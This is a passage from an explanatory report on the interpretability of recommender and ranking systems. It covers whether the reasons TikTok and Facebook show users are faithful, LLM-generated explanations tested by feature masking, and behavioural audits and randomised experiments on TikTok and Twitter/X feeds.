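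An explanation can also match a model's outputs while misdescribing how the model calculates them. Suppose a model predicts reoffending from age and criminal record, both of which are correlated with race. A second model that used race might reproduce many of the first model's predictions, but "the model predicted this because of your race" would be a false account of the first model's calculation.

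Rudin also argues that readable models need not be less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful features, she writes, simple and complex methods often perform about equally well. In her work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the methods differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. Reading the models helped her team find errors in the data, and correcting these improved accuracy more than changing the method did. In criminal justice, a list of three rules predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool with more than 130 inputs.

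She suggests that governments could ban unreadable models from some high-stakes decisions wherever a readable one performs equally well. A weaker rule would make organisations report how accurate a readable alternative is. For ranking, the weaker rule would require a company to train a readable model like ILMART on its own data and publish the difference in accuracy between it and the model in use, which nobody outside the company can measure now.

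Rudin limits the argument mainly to high-stakes decisions and to finding faults in models. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) gives online advertising as an example of a low-stakes use, and ordering one person's feed seems closer to advertising than to bail decisions, though a feed's effects on millions of people may still be important. The argument about finding faults applies more directly to ranking, since Kim gives the same reason for hand-crafting signals.

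The point about explanations applies most strongly to those meant to cover a whole model. A narrower claim, such as "changing this applicant's university would have put her first", can be entirely true even if nobody can read the model.

### Learned features, long lists and raw text

An additive model can still have unreadable inputs. Many feeds order items by a weighted sum of predicted actions, which is already an additive model with a straight line for each action, but the predictions come from a neural network. A search engine whose additive model included a curve for DeepRank's output would have the same problem. The whole system would be readable only if those inputs were too, and X has moved away from this by removing hand-engineered relevance features.

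A model's length can also make it hard to understand. Rudin cites the finding that people can keep about seven things in mind at once, and her examples have three rules or five terms. ILMART's model for WEB30K has 125 curves and heatmaps. Reading them one at a time can mislead when features are correlated. If two features are always equal, as in the toy feed model, a curve that rises by 3 points per unit and another that falls by 2 fit the data as well as two curves that each rise by half a point. Someone who read only the falling curve would think the model penalised that feature.

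Rudin answers that each explanation can be short even if the model is large. For example, a user comparing two items that differ mainly in price and distance can ignore the other 123 parts. But a short explanation isn't enough for a regulator who wants to know how the model treats small publishers in general, because that depends on many curves and on which feature values usually occur together.

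Readable models are hardest to build for raw text, images and video, which don't come as a list of meaningful features. Engineers can count matching words, but *Diagnosing LLM Reranker Behavior Under Fixed Evidence Pools* (2026) found that rankings by three large language models agreed only weakly with BM25, the word-matching formula. Kendall's tau was between 0.19 and 0.41, which means that about 60 to 70 percent of pairs were in the same order, assuming no ties. This shows that the models use something other than word matching as BM25 measures it, though another set of readable features might come closer. For recommenders, *Spectral Biclustering-Driven Scalability for Post-Hoc Explainability in Recommender Systems* (2026) warns that readable rules may miss complex interactions between users and items.

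Engineers can also restrict only part of a model. *Enhancing Interpretability and Effectiveness in Recommendation with Numerical Features* (2025) describes a way to train recommenders so that their output tends to move in one direction as a chosen numerical feature rises. Stricter designs guarantee this, so a hotel site that used one could truthfully state that a better guest rating never lowers a hotel's score if everything else stays the same, even if the rest of its model were an unreadable neural network.

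## Reasons shown to users

A hotel site with a readable model could show customers the points behind every result. Most feeds instead offer a single line, such as "You liked similar videos". Depending on how the company produces it, that line can be true and easy to understand yet have no connection to the calculation that ranked the video.

### Where the line comes from

The toy feed model from earlier multiplies the user's past likes for the author by 0.5 and adds the post's views in millions. Suppose a post has 3 million views and the user has liked one earlier post by its author. It scores 3.5, and the next post scores 2.5.

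The simplest way to explain this ranking is with a fixed template, "You liked this author's posts", displayed by a rule whenever the user has ever liked a post by this author. The rule checks the user's history and ignores the score. The message is true, but the post would still have come first without the like, with a score of 3. If the company switched to a model that ignored likes, users would see the same message.

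A service can also compute feature attributions and display the template for the largest one. With a baseline of 0 for both features, the views contribute 3 points and the like contributes 0.5, so the user sees "This post is popular". This explanation depends on the model, but it has the same problems as other attributions, including the choice of baseline and the difference between explaining a score and explaining an order.

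A language model can generate the sentence too. If its input contains only the user's history and the post, the sentence depends on the ranking model no more than the fixed template does. If its input includes the attributions, it can put them into words, though it may leave some out.

Fixed templates can be faithful when a written rule selected the item. Instagram's Explore page, for example, gets some of its candidates from a rule that selects whatever is trending. If the system recorded which source supplied a post, "This is trending" would correctly explain how the post became a candidate, but not why the ranking model then put it third instead of ninetieth.

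### TikTok's reasons for videos

TikTok began rolling out explanations for individual videos on December 20, 2022. According to Dazed, users open these through a question-mark icon, and the explanations cite factors such as previous interactions. Pixel Envy welcomed the tool in *TikTok to Begin Showing Users Why a Video Was Recommended to Them* but expected its reasons to be too vague to show why TikTok had chosen a particular video.

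Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, tested whether the reasons TikTok gave for recommending videos were true. They used automated accounts they controlled (sockpuppets) to collect a large set of recommended videos, along with TikTok's explanations where it gave any. They then compared the explanations with each account's activity and the videos' metadata.

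TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34 percent of the videos it recommended to an account that had never posted a comment. This figure covers only one reason and one account, not all TikTok explanations. Mousavi and colleagues report that many other explanations also didn't fit the accounts' behaviour.

People can tell that such an explanation is false without access to the ranking model, but they can't tell from the mismatch what caused it. For instance, TikTok's rule might count opening the comments as commenting, or it might use the behaviour of similar users.

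The explanations also always included generic reasons, such as "This video is popular in your country". A reason like this may be true, but it could apply equally well to many videos that TikTok ranked lower.

Comparing reasons with an account's behaviour can expose false ones, but it can't show that the remaining reasons are faithful. If an account had commented on ten cooking videos, "You commented on similar videos" would pass the check for an eleventh, even if the ranking model did not use comments. The results may also be out of date, since Mosnar (2025) found that findings from one-off TikTok audits often hold only briefly.

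According to *TikTok Search Recommendations* (2025), TikTok's app implies that its search suggestions come from users. But on its help pages, TikTok tells video creators that AI generates the suggestions from factors including comments on the video and what people search for after watching it. The paper argues that this documentation falls short of the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to explain the factors behind their recommendations.

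### Facebook's reasons for advertisements

Facebook introduced "Why am I seeing this ad?" in 2014. An advertiser sets conditions for who may see an ad, and Facebook's delivery system then decides which eligible users will see it. The early explanations covered only the advertiser's conditions.

The explanations did not even list all of the advertiser's conditions. In 2018, Andreou and co-authors found that an explanation revealed only one of the advertiser's chosen attributes, however many there were, as some of the same researchers note in *Exploring the Online Micro-targeting Practices of Small, Medium, and Large Businesses* (2022). *Facebook's Advertising Platform* (2018) criticized Facebook for showing only the two most innocuous features, usually location and age. Suppose an advertiser targets high-income adults in one city who like running. "You live in this city" would be a true reason,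 but the user would not learn that the advertiser had also selected her by income.

Meta has since moved much of the targeting from the first step to the second. With its Advantage+ tools, advertisers no longer need to specify an audience in detail, because a learned system finds likely customers from past purchases, browsing and the behaviour of similar users. *Why am I Still Seeing This* (Castleman and Korolova, 2024) examined how this affected the explanations. In early 2024, 201 people collected 3,868 Facebook ads and the accompanying explanations for the study, in three rounds about a week apart.

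The researchers examined ads for things available only in one area, such as a property listing or a local event, and expected the explanations to mention a specific place or something the user had done. But 67 percent of the explanations gave only generic details such as age, language or living in the United States. Another 17 percent mentioned an interest, and 16 percent mentioned activity such as a visit to the advertiser's website.

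Castleman and Korolova call the generic explanations unfaithful, but that depends on what the explanations are meant to explain. If an advertiser asked for adults in the United States and left the rest to Meta, "18 and older, in the United States" lists all the advertiser's choices. It answers "Why am I seeing this ad?" poorly, because it omits the learned system that picked one adult from millions. The researchers could not tell which ads used Advantage+, so they present it as a likely but unproven cause of the generic explanations.

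In 2023, Meta added a "Your activity" section that addresses the second step. It lists past actions that influenced the ad's delivery, and Meta generates the list with machine-learning models similar to those that deliver ads. But similar models can produce different outputs, as Google's duplicates did, so the list may not match the actions the delivery model used.

The explanations have become more detailed. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) describes a Facebook ad that one of its authors saw in November 2024. The ad's explanation cited his language, age group and country. It also listed his interactions with ads about video games, productivity and clothing, and with pages and posts about music, travel and graphic novels. This explanation gave much more than one attribute, but it didn't show which of the six topics made a difference.

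### What the apps show now

*Behind the Feed* (Guo and Wei, 2026) surveys the mobile apps of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, X and LinkedIn. It records 210 "transparency cues", meaning labels, explanations and controls about how a platform selects or moderates content.

| Subject of the cue | Number of cues | Visible alongside the content | Links to a history, log or public archive | Offers a way to contest the decision |
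|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and ranking | 114 | 9% | 7% | 2% |
| Advertising | 67 | 36% | 25% | 0% |
| Moderation | 29 | 14% | 14% | 31% |

Users typically had to take two actions to reach a cue in a menu or information panel, and four to reach one in the settings. The survey counts types of interface element on particular accounts and devices, so it doesn't measure how often users see them. Guo and Wei also chose not to judge whether the explanations were faithful.

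Linking a reason to the user's history would still help users check it. If "You liked similar videos" opened a list of those videos, a user who had never liked any would notice the error. But users couldn't tell from the list whether their likes had affected the ranking.

### Reasons from a language model

In August 2026, Cao, Dombe and colleagues at Walmart tested a version of that question in *Beyond Ranking Accuracy*. They studied systems that predict which of a customer's past purchases she will buy again in her next order. They described each customer and product with 28 features, such as how often she buys the product and the number of days since she last bought it.

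A language model received these features as text. It returned a score between 0 and 1, the names of exactly three features that supported its judgement, and a short explanation for the customer. It had no access to the scores or learned parameters of the study's two ranking models (a set of decision trees and a neural network).

To find out whether the three features mattered, the researchers masked them:

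1. For each customer and product, replace the values of the three cited features with their medians in the training data.
2. Have a trained ranking model score the products again.
3. Compare the new order with what the customer bought next, and measure how far NDCG has fallen.
4. Repeat with three random features, and with the three that an attribution method rates as most important.

The table shows how much NDCG for the top five products, on a scale of 0 to 100, fell when the decision trees did the ranking. Instacart and DC are public grocery datasets, and the third is private.

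| How the three features were chosen | Instacart | DC | Private data |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | −0.65 | 0.73 | 1.88 |
| SHAP, applied to the decision trees | 3.88 | 8.41 | 12.58 |
| Attribution for the neural network | 3.61 | 11.17 | 14.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.16 | −1.51 | 7.35 |
| GPT-4o | 4.59 | −3.23 | 5.89 |
| GPT-4o, also given percentiles | 2.26 | 1.15 | 10.15 |

A negative number means the ranking improved after masking. On Instacart, GPT-4o's features mattered slightly more than SHAP's. On DC, masking GPT-4o's features did not make the ranking less accurate, so a customer could have received convincing reasons based on features that contributed nothing to its accuracy.

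The percentiles showed GPT-4o whether each value was high or low compared with other products. This version also had different instructions. It beat the original GPT-4o version on all 18 of the study's masking measures for the private data, but on only 7 of 18 for Instacart and 8 of 18 for DC. Each test covered only 100 customers, so small differences may be due to chance. Both language models were more than a year old by the time of the study, and newer ones may choose features better.

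The masking test measures whether features help predict purchases, not why a particular model ranked a product where it did. In two of the three datasets, the features chosen for the neural network scored higher than those SHAP chose for the decision trees, although the decision trees did the ranking. A feature could also change the order greatly without affecting its accuracy. Cao and colleagues therefore call features that pass the test "outcome-grounded" and don't claim that the explanations are completely faithful.

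They also checked 3,599 explanations from the Instacart data against the features the language model had cited. When an explanation mentioned a kind of reason, such as frequency or recency, the cited features supported it about 95 percent of the time, and the numbers matched the data in 99.6 percent of cases. The explanations left out about a quarter of the kinds of reason the language model had cited. The language model was therefore much better at describing the evidence than at choosing it. An audit that compares reasons with recorded behaviour, like the one of TikTok, would pass almost all of these sentences.

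### When the language model also does the ranking

In the masking test, the language model gave reasons for another model's ranking of products. Its reasons could match that model's calculation only if both models happened to rely on the same features. The study also ranked products by the language model's own scores, and one might expect a model to give better reasons for its own ranking.

GPT-4o's rankings were usable but not competitive. On Instacart, its NDCG for the top five was 65.7, compared with 69.6 for the decision trees and 63.0 for a simple rule that ranks products by how often the customer buys them. On the other two datasets, it did worse than the simple rule.

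The language model's stated reasons could be unfaithful even for its own scores. The published prompt asks for the score before the features and the explanation. Because a language model generates its output in order, the score was already fixed when the reasons were generated. The features might still have determined the score, but the text naming them could not have affected it. Putting the reasons first would let that text influence the score without guaranteeing that it does.

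A direct test would mask the three cited features in the language model's own input and ask it to score the product again. Cao and colleagues masked features only for the trained ranking models, and say their results don't reveal the language model's internal reasoning.

They recommend using a trained model to rank the products, a separate test to identify the features that matter, and a language model to put those features into words. They add that fixed templates might write the explanations just as well, since the evidence is already a short list of numbers. X's Phoenix, although built like a language model, outputs only probabilities, so X would need a separate method to produce reasons for its rankings.

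### Short reasons and complete ones

Facebook users interviewed for *To Explain Or Not To Explain* (2025) asked for concise, non-technical explanations, particularly when a recommendation was unfamiliar or didn't match their expectations. A complete explanation could hardly be that short or simple, because a single ranking on Explore combines dozens of predictions.

Users' ratings are poor evidence that a reason is faithful. Alam, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the "Why"*, showed 120 people scenarios with explanations in the style of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X. Participants generally found the explanations satisfactory, but many doubted that the platforms fully disclose how their algorithms work. Participants who knew more about algorithms gave higher ratings, and this knowledge mattered more than the platform or the style of explanation. Participants could not notice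 false claims about their own behaviour because they judged scenarios, not reasons for their own feeds.

A short reason can avoid misleading users, but someone has to decide what it leaves out. If a company always shows the most innocuous attribute, every reason can be true while users get the wrong idea of how advertisers target them. The company could instead publish its rule for choosing reasons, for example that it always names the past action whose removal would lower the post's rank the most.

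A counterfactual such as "Without your like on Tuesday, this video would have been tenth" can answer one question completely in a few words. The company would check it before displaying it by running the ranking again without the like. It could wait to do this until a user taps the icon, provided it had kept the original candidates, inputs and model version. The explanation would also identify an action the user could undo, although undoing it might not change her feed for long. *When 'For You' Isn't for You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that unwanted topics often returned to TikTok feeds once accounts stopped marking videos "Not Interested".

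## Testing a ranking system from outside

Outsiders can test how a like affects a feed by giving two accounts the same history, using only one of them to like a video, and comparing the feeds. They need this comparison because they can't rerun the platform's ranking model without the like. Researchers call this method a behavioural audit, because they infer what the system does from its inputs and outputs alone.

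### Four designs

Researchers control every action of automated accounts (sock puppets), such as those that tested TikTok's explanations, so they can vary one action and keep the rest the same. However, *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) points out that these accounts often behave artificially and with less variety than real people.

Donated data come from real users, who request their history from a platform under EU privacy law or install a browser extension that records their feed. Mosnar and colleagues cite a study by Zannettou and co-authors in which TikTok users who donated their histories left most videos unfinished. Donated data show what people saw and did, but not what they would have seen if they had acted differently. If a volunteer's feed fills with cooking videos, she may have taken up cooking, or TikTok may have begun promoting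 such videos. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (Masood, Kannan and colleagues, 2026), which uses donated TikTok data, states that it does not aim to reverse-engineer the algorithm.

In a holdout, the company withholds the ranked feed from a random group of users. The company can follow millions of people and log exactly what appeared on their screens, but no one else can run the test, and the company chooses whether to publish the results.

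Independent researchers can also recruit real users and randomly assign them to different feeds. These experiments are smaller, but unlike tests with automated accounts, they can measure users' opinions.

### A difference between two averages

A causal claim from a randomised experiment rests on a simple estimate:

$$\text{effect} = \bar{Y}_{\text{assigned to feed 1}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{assigned to feed 2}}$$

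Here $\bar{Y}$ is the average outcome in a group, such as the share of people who hold a certain opinion at the end of the experiment. Because feeds are assigned at random, the two groups should be alike on average at the start. If they later differ by more than chance can explain, the assigned feed is the likely cause.

When people choose their own feeds, those who choose a ranked feed may already differ from those who choose a chronological one. If users of the ranked feed are more conservative, the feed may have changed their opinions, or conservatives may have been more likely to choose it.

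The estimate, called the intention-to-treat effect, counts everyone under the feed they were assigned, even if they switched back after a day. Moving those people to the other group would undo the randomisation, since they may have stronger opinions than people who don't switch. But keeping them in their assigned group usually makes the measured effect smaller than the effect of actually using the feed.

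The same subtraction works for automated accounts, with the share of cooking videos in a feed as the outcome, but it then measures an effect on feeds rather than on people.

### Marking TikTok videos "Not Interested"

Kaplan and colleagues used automated accounts to test whether TikTok users can get rid of a topic. They ran the experiment five times each for cooking, fitness and sports betting.

In each run, an account first searched for the topic and watched 25 of the results. It then went through 200 videos on TikTok's main feed, the For You page, watching those on the topic in full and skipping the rest within two seconds. ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo classified each video as on or off the topic from its text, and its labels matched those of human raters about 94 to 96 percent of the time.

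The feed adapted quickly. In the researchers' example runs of 200 videos each, one account saw 89 videos about cooking, another saw 89 about sports betting, and a third saw 76 about fitness. Accounts that skipped everything saw 17 videos about cooking and three about each of the other topics.

The researchers then cloned the trained accounts by recording the app's messages to TikTok's servers about what an account had watched and sending the same messages from new accounts. In a check, four clones received about as many cooking videos as the original, and far more than three fresh accounts did. Cloning let the researchers treat accounts with the same viewing history differently.

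Some clones now skipped videos on the topic, which is an implicit signal. Others sent an explicit signal by watching each one and then marking it "Not Interested". In a trial with cooking, two accounts followed each of these rules for 200 videos:

| What the accounts did with cooking videos | Share of cooking videos in their feeds |
|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Marked them "Not Interested" | 4.75% |

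The last figure did not differ significantly from that of accounts with no interest in cooking. In the full experiment, marking reduced the topic significantly more than skipping did in 10 of the 15 runs, and about as much in the other five.

In the final phase, some accounts carried on as before, while others went back to watching the topic. Kaplan and colleagues counted a "relapse" if the accounts that went back saw significantly more of the topic than those that carried on.

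| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after marking "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Total | 11 of 15 | 5 of 15 |

The topic came back in a third of the runs that used the "Not Interested" button, and only after the accounts had started watching videos about it again. Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your 'Not Interested' requests?* reports that topics may reappear within minutes after users stop pressing the button. But no account stopped pressing the button and then skipped the videos, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen to a user who did.

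Whether a relapse is a fault depends on the user. Someone who watches cooking videos again may have changed her mind, but someone trying to give up gambling may have lapsed for one evening.

A relapse also had to be large to count. If an account that kept marking videos saw 20 on the topic, the other account would have had to see about 39. The significance test treats the 200 videos as independent, although each recommendation may depend on how the account responded to earlier ones. The pattern across 15 runs is therefore better evidence than the result of any single run.

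Kaplan and colleagues don't claim that real users would see the same rates. Real users also like, comment and follow, and they may find a new interest that displaces the old one. TikTok had not responded to Northeastern Global News when the article appeared.

### Drift and rabbit holes

A related worry is that a feed leads people from an ordinary interest to extreme content. Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, tested this in September 2025 and January 2026 with 68 automated accounts that appeared to be in the United States. The accounts used TikTok's website for about an hour a day. GPT-4.1, a language model, judged each video's topic and stance from its description and audio transcript. If the video matched the account's interests, the account watched it in full, liked it and bookmarked it.

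The researchers define drift as a gradual change over time, and they measure three kinds:

- Preference-aligned drift is a change in the share of videos that match any of the account's interests.
- Polarisation-topic drift is a change in the balance between a polarising topic and a neutral one, cooking.
- Polarisation-stance drift is a change in the balance between the two sides of a polarising topic.

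In one test, 32 accounts each first watched 25 videos on one side of a polarising topic. They then spent 15 days on the For You page, where they also watched any cooking videos that came up. The table shows how many videos on its topic each group of eight accounts saw.

| Topic | Videos on the topic |
|---|---|
| US politics | 5,117 |
| Flat earth | 735 |
| Vaccines | 126 |
| Climate change | 6 |

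Cooking eventually took over the feeds of the last three groups. Politics grew to between 60 and 80 percent of the feed after the first day and stayed there apart from two short dips. Pecher and colleagues report no polarisation-topic drift for politics because the balance between politics and cooking then remained stable, though a user whose feed was two-thirds politics for two weeks might still call it a rabbit hole.

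When accounts started with both cooking and a polarising topic, cooking videos displaced almost everything else, including most of the political videos. Whether TikTok promotes political videos therefore depends on what else the account is used to watch.

Accounts that began with one side of US politics mostly kept seeing that side. Four other accounts watched both sides equally, but their feeds favoured left-leaning videos. On a scale from −1 (all left-leaning) to 1 (all right-leaning), the balance moved from about −0.7 to −0.8 over nine days. If the scale is the difference between the two sides divided by their total, the left-leaning share rose from about 85 to 90 percent. Pecher and colleagues caution that political events at the time may explain this result. The result also differs from that of an earlier audit they cite, which found that TikTok favoured right-leaning videos around the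 2024 election.

In *ClipMind*, Gong, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) collected TikTok feeds and used AI models to compare the videos. They found no evidence of rabbit holes of extreme content for two niche interests, war and mental health. For two mainstream interests, food and beauty care, TikTok recommended more and more similar videos.

The two studies agree more than their headlines suggest. In both, feeds adapted strongly to an interest in food, and Pecher and colleagues also found that TikTok showed fewer videos about vaccines and climate change over time. US politics is the main exception, and it was not among the four interests that Gong and colleagues report. The two teams also asked different questions, and a feed can fill with one topic without its videos becoming more extreme.

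Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi ran 30 new TikTok accounts for seven days in *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (2026). Mental-health videos soon made up about 45 percent of daily recommendations for accounts that engaged with them. Amnesty International's *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025) reports that, within three to four hours, test accounts that were registered as teenagers in France and engaged with mental-health content had received videos that romanticised suicide.

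All of these results could be true of the same feed. Suppose a teenager's account is shown 200 videos, of which 90 are about mental health and three romanticise suicide, spread evenly throughout. A study of topics would report that mental health made up 45 percent of the feed. A study of drift would report that extreme content didn't increase. A study of children's safety would report that the account received harmful videos within hours. "TikTok has rabbit holes" could summarise the first and third findings, and "TikTok has no rabbit holes" could summarise the second. A report should therefore state whether it measured the share of each topic, drift, or exposure to harmful videos.

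### How quickly findings expire

In January and February 2025, Mosnar and colleagues repeated earlier audits of TikTok. The main one, by Boeker and Urman, was more than three and a half years old by then. They ran pairs of automated accounts that differed in one respect, such as location, how long they watched certain videos, or whether they liked or followed anything. Each account went through four sessions of 250 videos.

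The original audits found that following a creator affected the feed most, but in the 2025 repeat, watching had the strongest effect. The original audits also found that watching beyond 75 percent of a video made little further difference, whereas in the repeat, watching a video four times had a strong effect. About 36 percent of videos in the repeat matched the accounts' interests, which is consistent with the 30 to 50 percent that an earlier audit reported.

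TikTok may have changed its algorithm, but Mosnar and colleagues found other possible reasons for the differences. They requested the accounts' data from TikTok. The records of watched videos were almost complete, but likes and follows were missing for most accounts. Likes and follows made by hand on the website were also missing, while those made in the mobile app appeared. Following may therefore have seemed to have a weak effect because TikTok's website never registered it. The same problem could affect the likes in Pecher and colleagues' study, which also used the website, whereas Kaplan and colleagues used the app.

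The original audits also had flaws. In some tests, accounts spent less time watching the videos they were supposed to like than the other videos.

The results also depend on how similarity is measured. To test the effect of location, Mosnar and colleagues compared hashtags on videos shown in different countries. By a strict measure of overlap, feeds from different countries were far less alike than feeds within the United States. By a looser measure, which counted two videos as similar if they shared any hashtag, similarity was about 65 percent between countries and 80 to 90 percent within the United States.

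Even a figure as basic as the similarity between the TikTok feeds of two identical accounts is uncertain. Mosnar and colleagues report that it was 35 percent in the original audit but only 10 percent in theirs, and conclude that TikTok's recommendations had become more varied. But in their location test, the strict measure gave 25 to 38 percent for US accounts that behaved identically, a range that includes the original 35 percent.

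Repeating the audits took about nine person-months. Boeker and Urman's published code was missing parts. TikTok changed its web pages several times during the work, and banned five of the accounts before the audit ended and 15 more afterwards. An outsider checking whether a finding from 2022 still holds may have to redo most of the work.

### Twitter's holdout group

When Twitter introduced its ranked timeline in 2016, it kept a random 1 percent of users on a chronological one. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) compared this group (nearly 2 million daily active accounts) with a sample of 4 percent of the other users. Most of the researchers worked at Twitter and had the data to count a tweet as seen only if at least half of it had been on the screen for half a second.

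They measured how much further a set of tweets reached in the ranked timeline:

$$\text{amplification} = \left( \frac{\text{share of ranked-timeline users who saw the tweets}}{\text{share of chronological-timeline users who saw them}} - 1 \right) \times 100\%$$

Legislators in seven countries posted the tweets from 3,634 accounts between April and August 2020. In the UK, amplification was 176 percent for the Conservatives and 112 percent for Labour. If 10 in every 100 users with a chronological timeline had seen tweets from each party, about 28 in 100 users with a ranked timeline would have seen the Conservatives' tweets and about 21 in 100 would have seen Labour's. The gap was wider in Canada, where amplification was 167 percent for the Conservatives and 43 percent for the Liberals. The main right-wing party had significantly higher amplification than the main left-wing party in every country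 except Germany, where the difference was not significant. Far-left and far-right parties generally had less amplification than moderate ones.

When Huszár and colleagues measured each politician separately, however, they found no significant link between party and amplification. Both results can be correct because politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose two politicians from the same party each reach 10 of 100 users in the chronological timeline, with no overlap, and 20 in the ranked one. Each politician's amplification is 100 percent. If their ranked audiences are also separate, the party's reach doubles from 20 to 40 users, so its amplification is also 100 percent. If the ranked timeline shows both politicians to the same 20 users, the party's reach stays at 20 and its amplification is 0 percent.

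The comparison is imperfect even with millions of users. If someone with a ranked timeline retweets a post she would otherwise have missed, her followers in the chronological group may see it too. This makes the groups more alike, so Huszár and colleagues think their figures probably understate the effect. Twitter had also used differences between the groups to improve its ranking, so the ranked timeline changed during the experiment, partly in response to its results.

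As in Milli and colleagues' study, the figures can't separate ranking from retrieval, and they describe a system that Twitter has since replaced.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Huszár and colleagues measured what people saw but not whether it changed them. Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users how tweets made them feel, but compared the two timelines at a single moment. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues tracked people's political opinions over about seven weeks in the summer of 2023 (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026).

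The researchers recruited US users of X through the survey company YouGov and paid them to use either the algorithmic "For you" feed or the chronological "Following" feed, which they assigned at random. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed before the experiment and 3,759 the algorithmic one. The researchers analysed these groups separately to measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and off.

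The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between people who had to switch feeds and people who stayed on the same one. The brackets give 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 (0.7 to 9.7) | −1.6 |
| Prioritised issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9 |
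| Considered investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0 |
| Did not have a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8 |
| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 (0.5 to 7.0) | +0.2 |

For example, 25.2 percent of those who switched to the algorithmic feed considered the investigations unacceptable, compared with 19.6 percent of those who stayed on the chronological one. None of the differences in the last column was statistically significant.

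The intervals are wide, and several almost reach zero. The evidence is stronger when the researchers combine all the questions about policy and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved this index in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations (0.04 to 0.21), roughly enough to move someone from the middle of the group to the 55th percentile. The switch had no detectable effect on which party people identified with or how they felt about the other side.

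About 85 percent of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed most or all of the time. The results were similar after adjusting for those who hadn't.

Some participants also installed a browser extension that captured the first 100 posts in both of their feeds. Conservative posts made up 17.1 percent of the algorithmic feed and 14.6 percent of the chronological one, while liberal posts made up 33.0 and 32.0 percent. The largest difference was in posts from news organisations, which made up 11.3 percent of the algorithmic feed and 26.7 percent of the chronological one.

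Gauthier and colleagues suggest that switching the algorithm off had so little effect because the algorithmic feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and those accounts remain in a chronological feed. The data support part of this explanation. After seven weeks with the algorithm, the share of posts by conservative accounts in people's chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher than for people who had stayed on the chronological feed. This could also help explain why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which only switched the algorithm off, found no effect on political attitudes.

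Another explanation is that the two groups contained different kinds of people. The experiment assigned feeds at random, but participants had chosen their earlier feeds themselves. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were older and more likely to have a college education. Adjusting for these differences didn't remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues can't rule out differences in personality, such as a greater desire for control.

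The length of an experiment may also affect its results. In *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), participants used each of Twitter/X's timelines for one week, and switching timelines changed what news they saw more than it changed their perceptions.

Automated accounts can show what X recommends to someone with no history. For *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024), Ye, Luceri and Ferrara ran 120 accounts on X from October 2 to November 19, 2024, around the US presidential election. Thirty followed nobody, and their feeds leaned right. The accounts never liked or replied to anything, because the researchers wanted to measure X's default recommendations without the effects of later behaviour. The result applies to new accounts during an election campaign, and is weak evidence of what X recommends to someone who has used it for ten years.

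### What each design can support

Each design supports a specific claim that is easy to turn into a much broader one:

| Design | A claim the evidence supports | A broader claim it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Automated accounts (Kaplan and colleagues) | In 5 of 15 runs on TikTok's app, accounts that had marked a topic "Not Interested" and then watched it again saw significantly more of it than accounts that kept marking it. | The "Not Interested" button doesn't work. |
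| Donated data (Zannettou and co-authors) | TikTok users who donated their histories left most videos unfinished. | TikTok's algorithm is bad at predicting what people want. |
| Company holdout (Huszár and colleagues) | From April to August 2020, Twitter's ranked timeline increased the reach of British Conservative politicians, as a group, more than that of Labour politicians. | Twitter's ranking model favoured conservative views. |
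| Randomised experiment (Gauthier and colleagues) | Among US users of X's chronological feed, seven weeks on the algorithmic feed in 2023 moved opinions on policy and current events slightly to the right. | Social media algorithms make people more conservative. |

### Why the mechanism stays hidden

The broader claim about Twitter's ranking model concerns how the model works, and several mechanisms could produce the same amplification. The model might have learned to rank posts with conservative views higher. It might instead favor posts likely to get replies, without representing politics at all, if conservative politicians happen to write more such posts. Huszár and colleagues do not identify the cause, but they mention that parties use Twitter differently.

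The same problem arises on TikTok. Suppose that marking cooking videos "Not Interested" cuts their share of a feed from 30 to 5 percent. The retrieval stage may have stopped selecting cooking videos as candidates, or it may still select just as many while the ranking model scores them low or a written rule removes them. The feed looks the same in each case, so an outside tester would need a list of the candidates and their scores to tell which happened. Bekavac and Mayer's reading of X's code shows how many such stages a post can pass through.

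Researchers can learn more about causes by changing one part of a feed. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes two experiments in which a browser extension moved hostile partisan posts up or down in real users' X feeds. This changed how participants felt about the other party, without a measurable effect on how much time they spent on X. The researchers know which posts moved because they wrote the rule. The experiments show how such posts affect people, but not why X's model ranks them where it does.

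Observing a system's behaviour can also rule out some explanations of how it works. According to Northeastern Global News, Piotr Sapiezynski, who analysed Amnesty International's tests and also worked on the "Not Interested" study, said that the test accounts never liked or shared the sad videos, and only watched them and skipped others. A feed can therefore move from sad videos towards videos about suicide without likes or shares, although the tests don't show which part of TikTok's system responded to the watching.

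## What documentation can truthfully say

The engineers who run a feed can look up much of what outside testers have to infer, such as which videos reached the ranking model and what scores it gave them, and their company could publish this information. How long it stays accurate depends on which part of the system it describes, because training may change the learned parameters every hour while the written rules stay the same for months.

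### Existing forms

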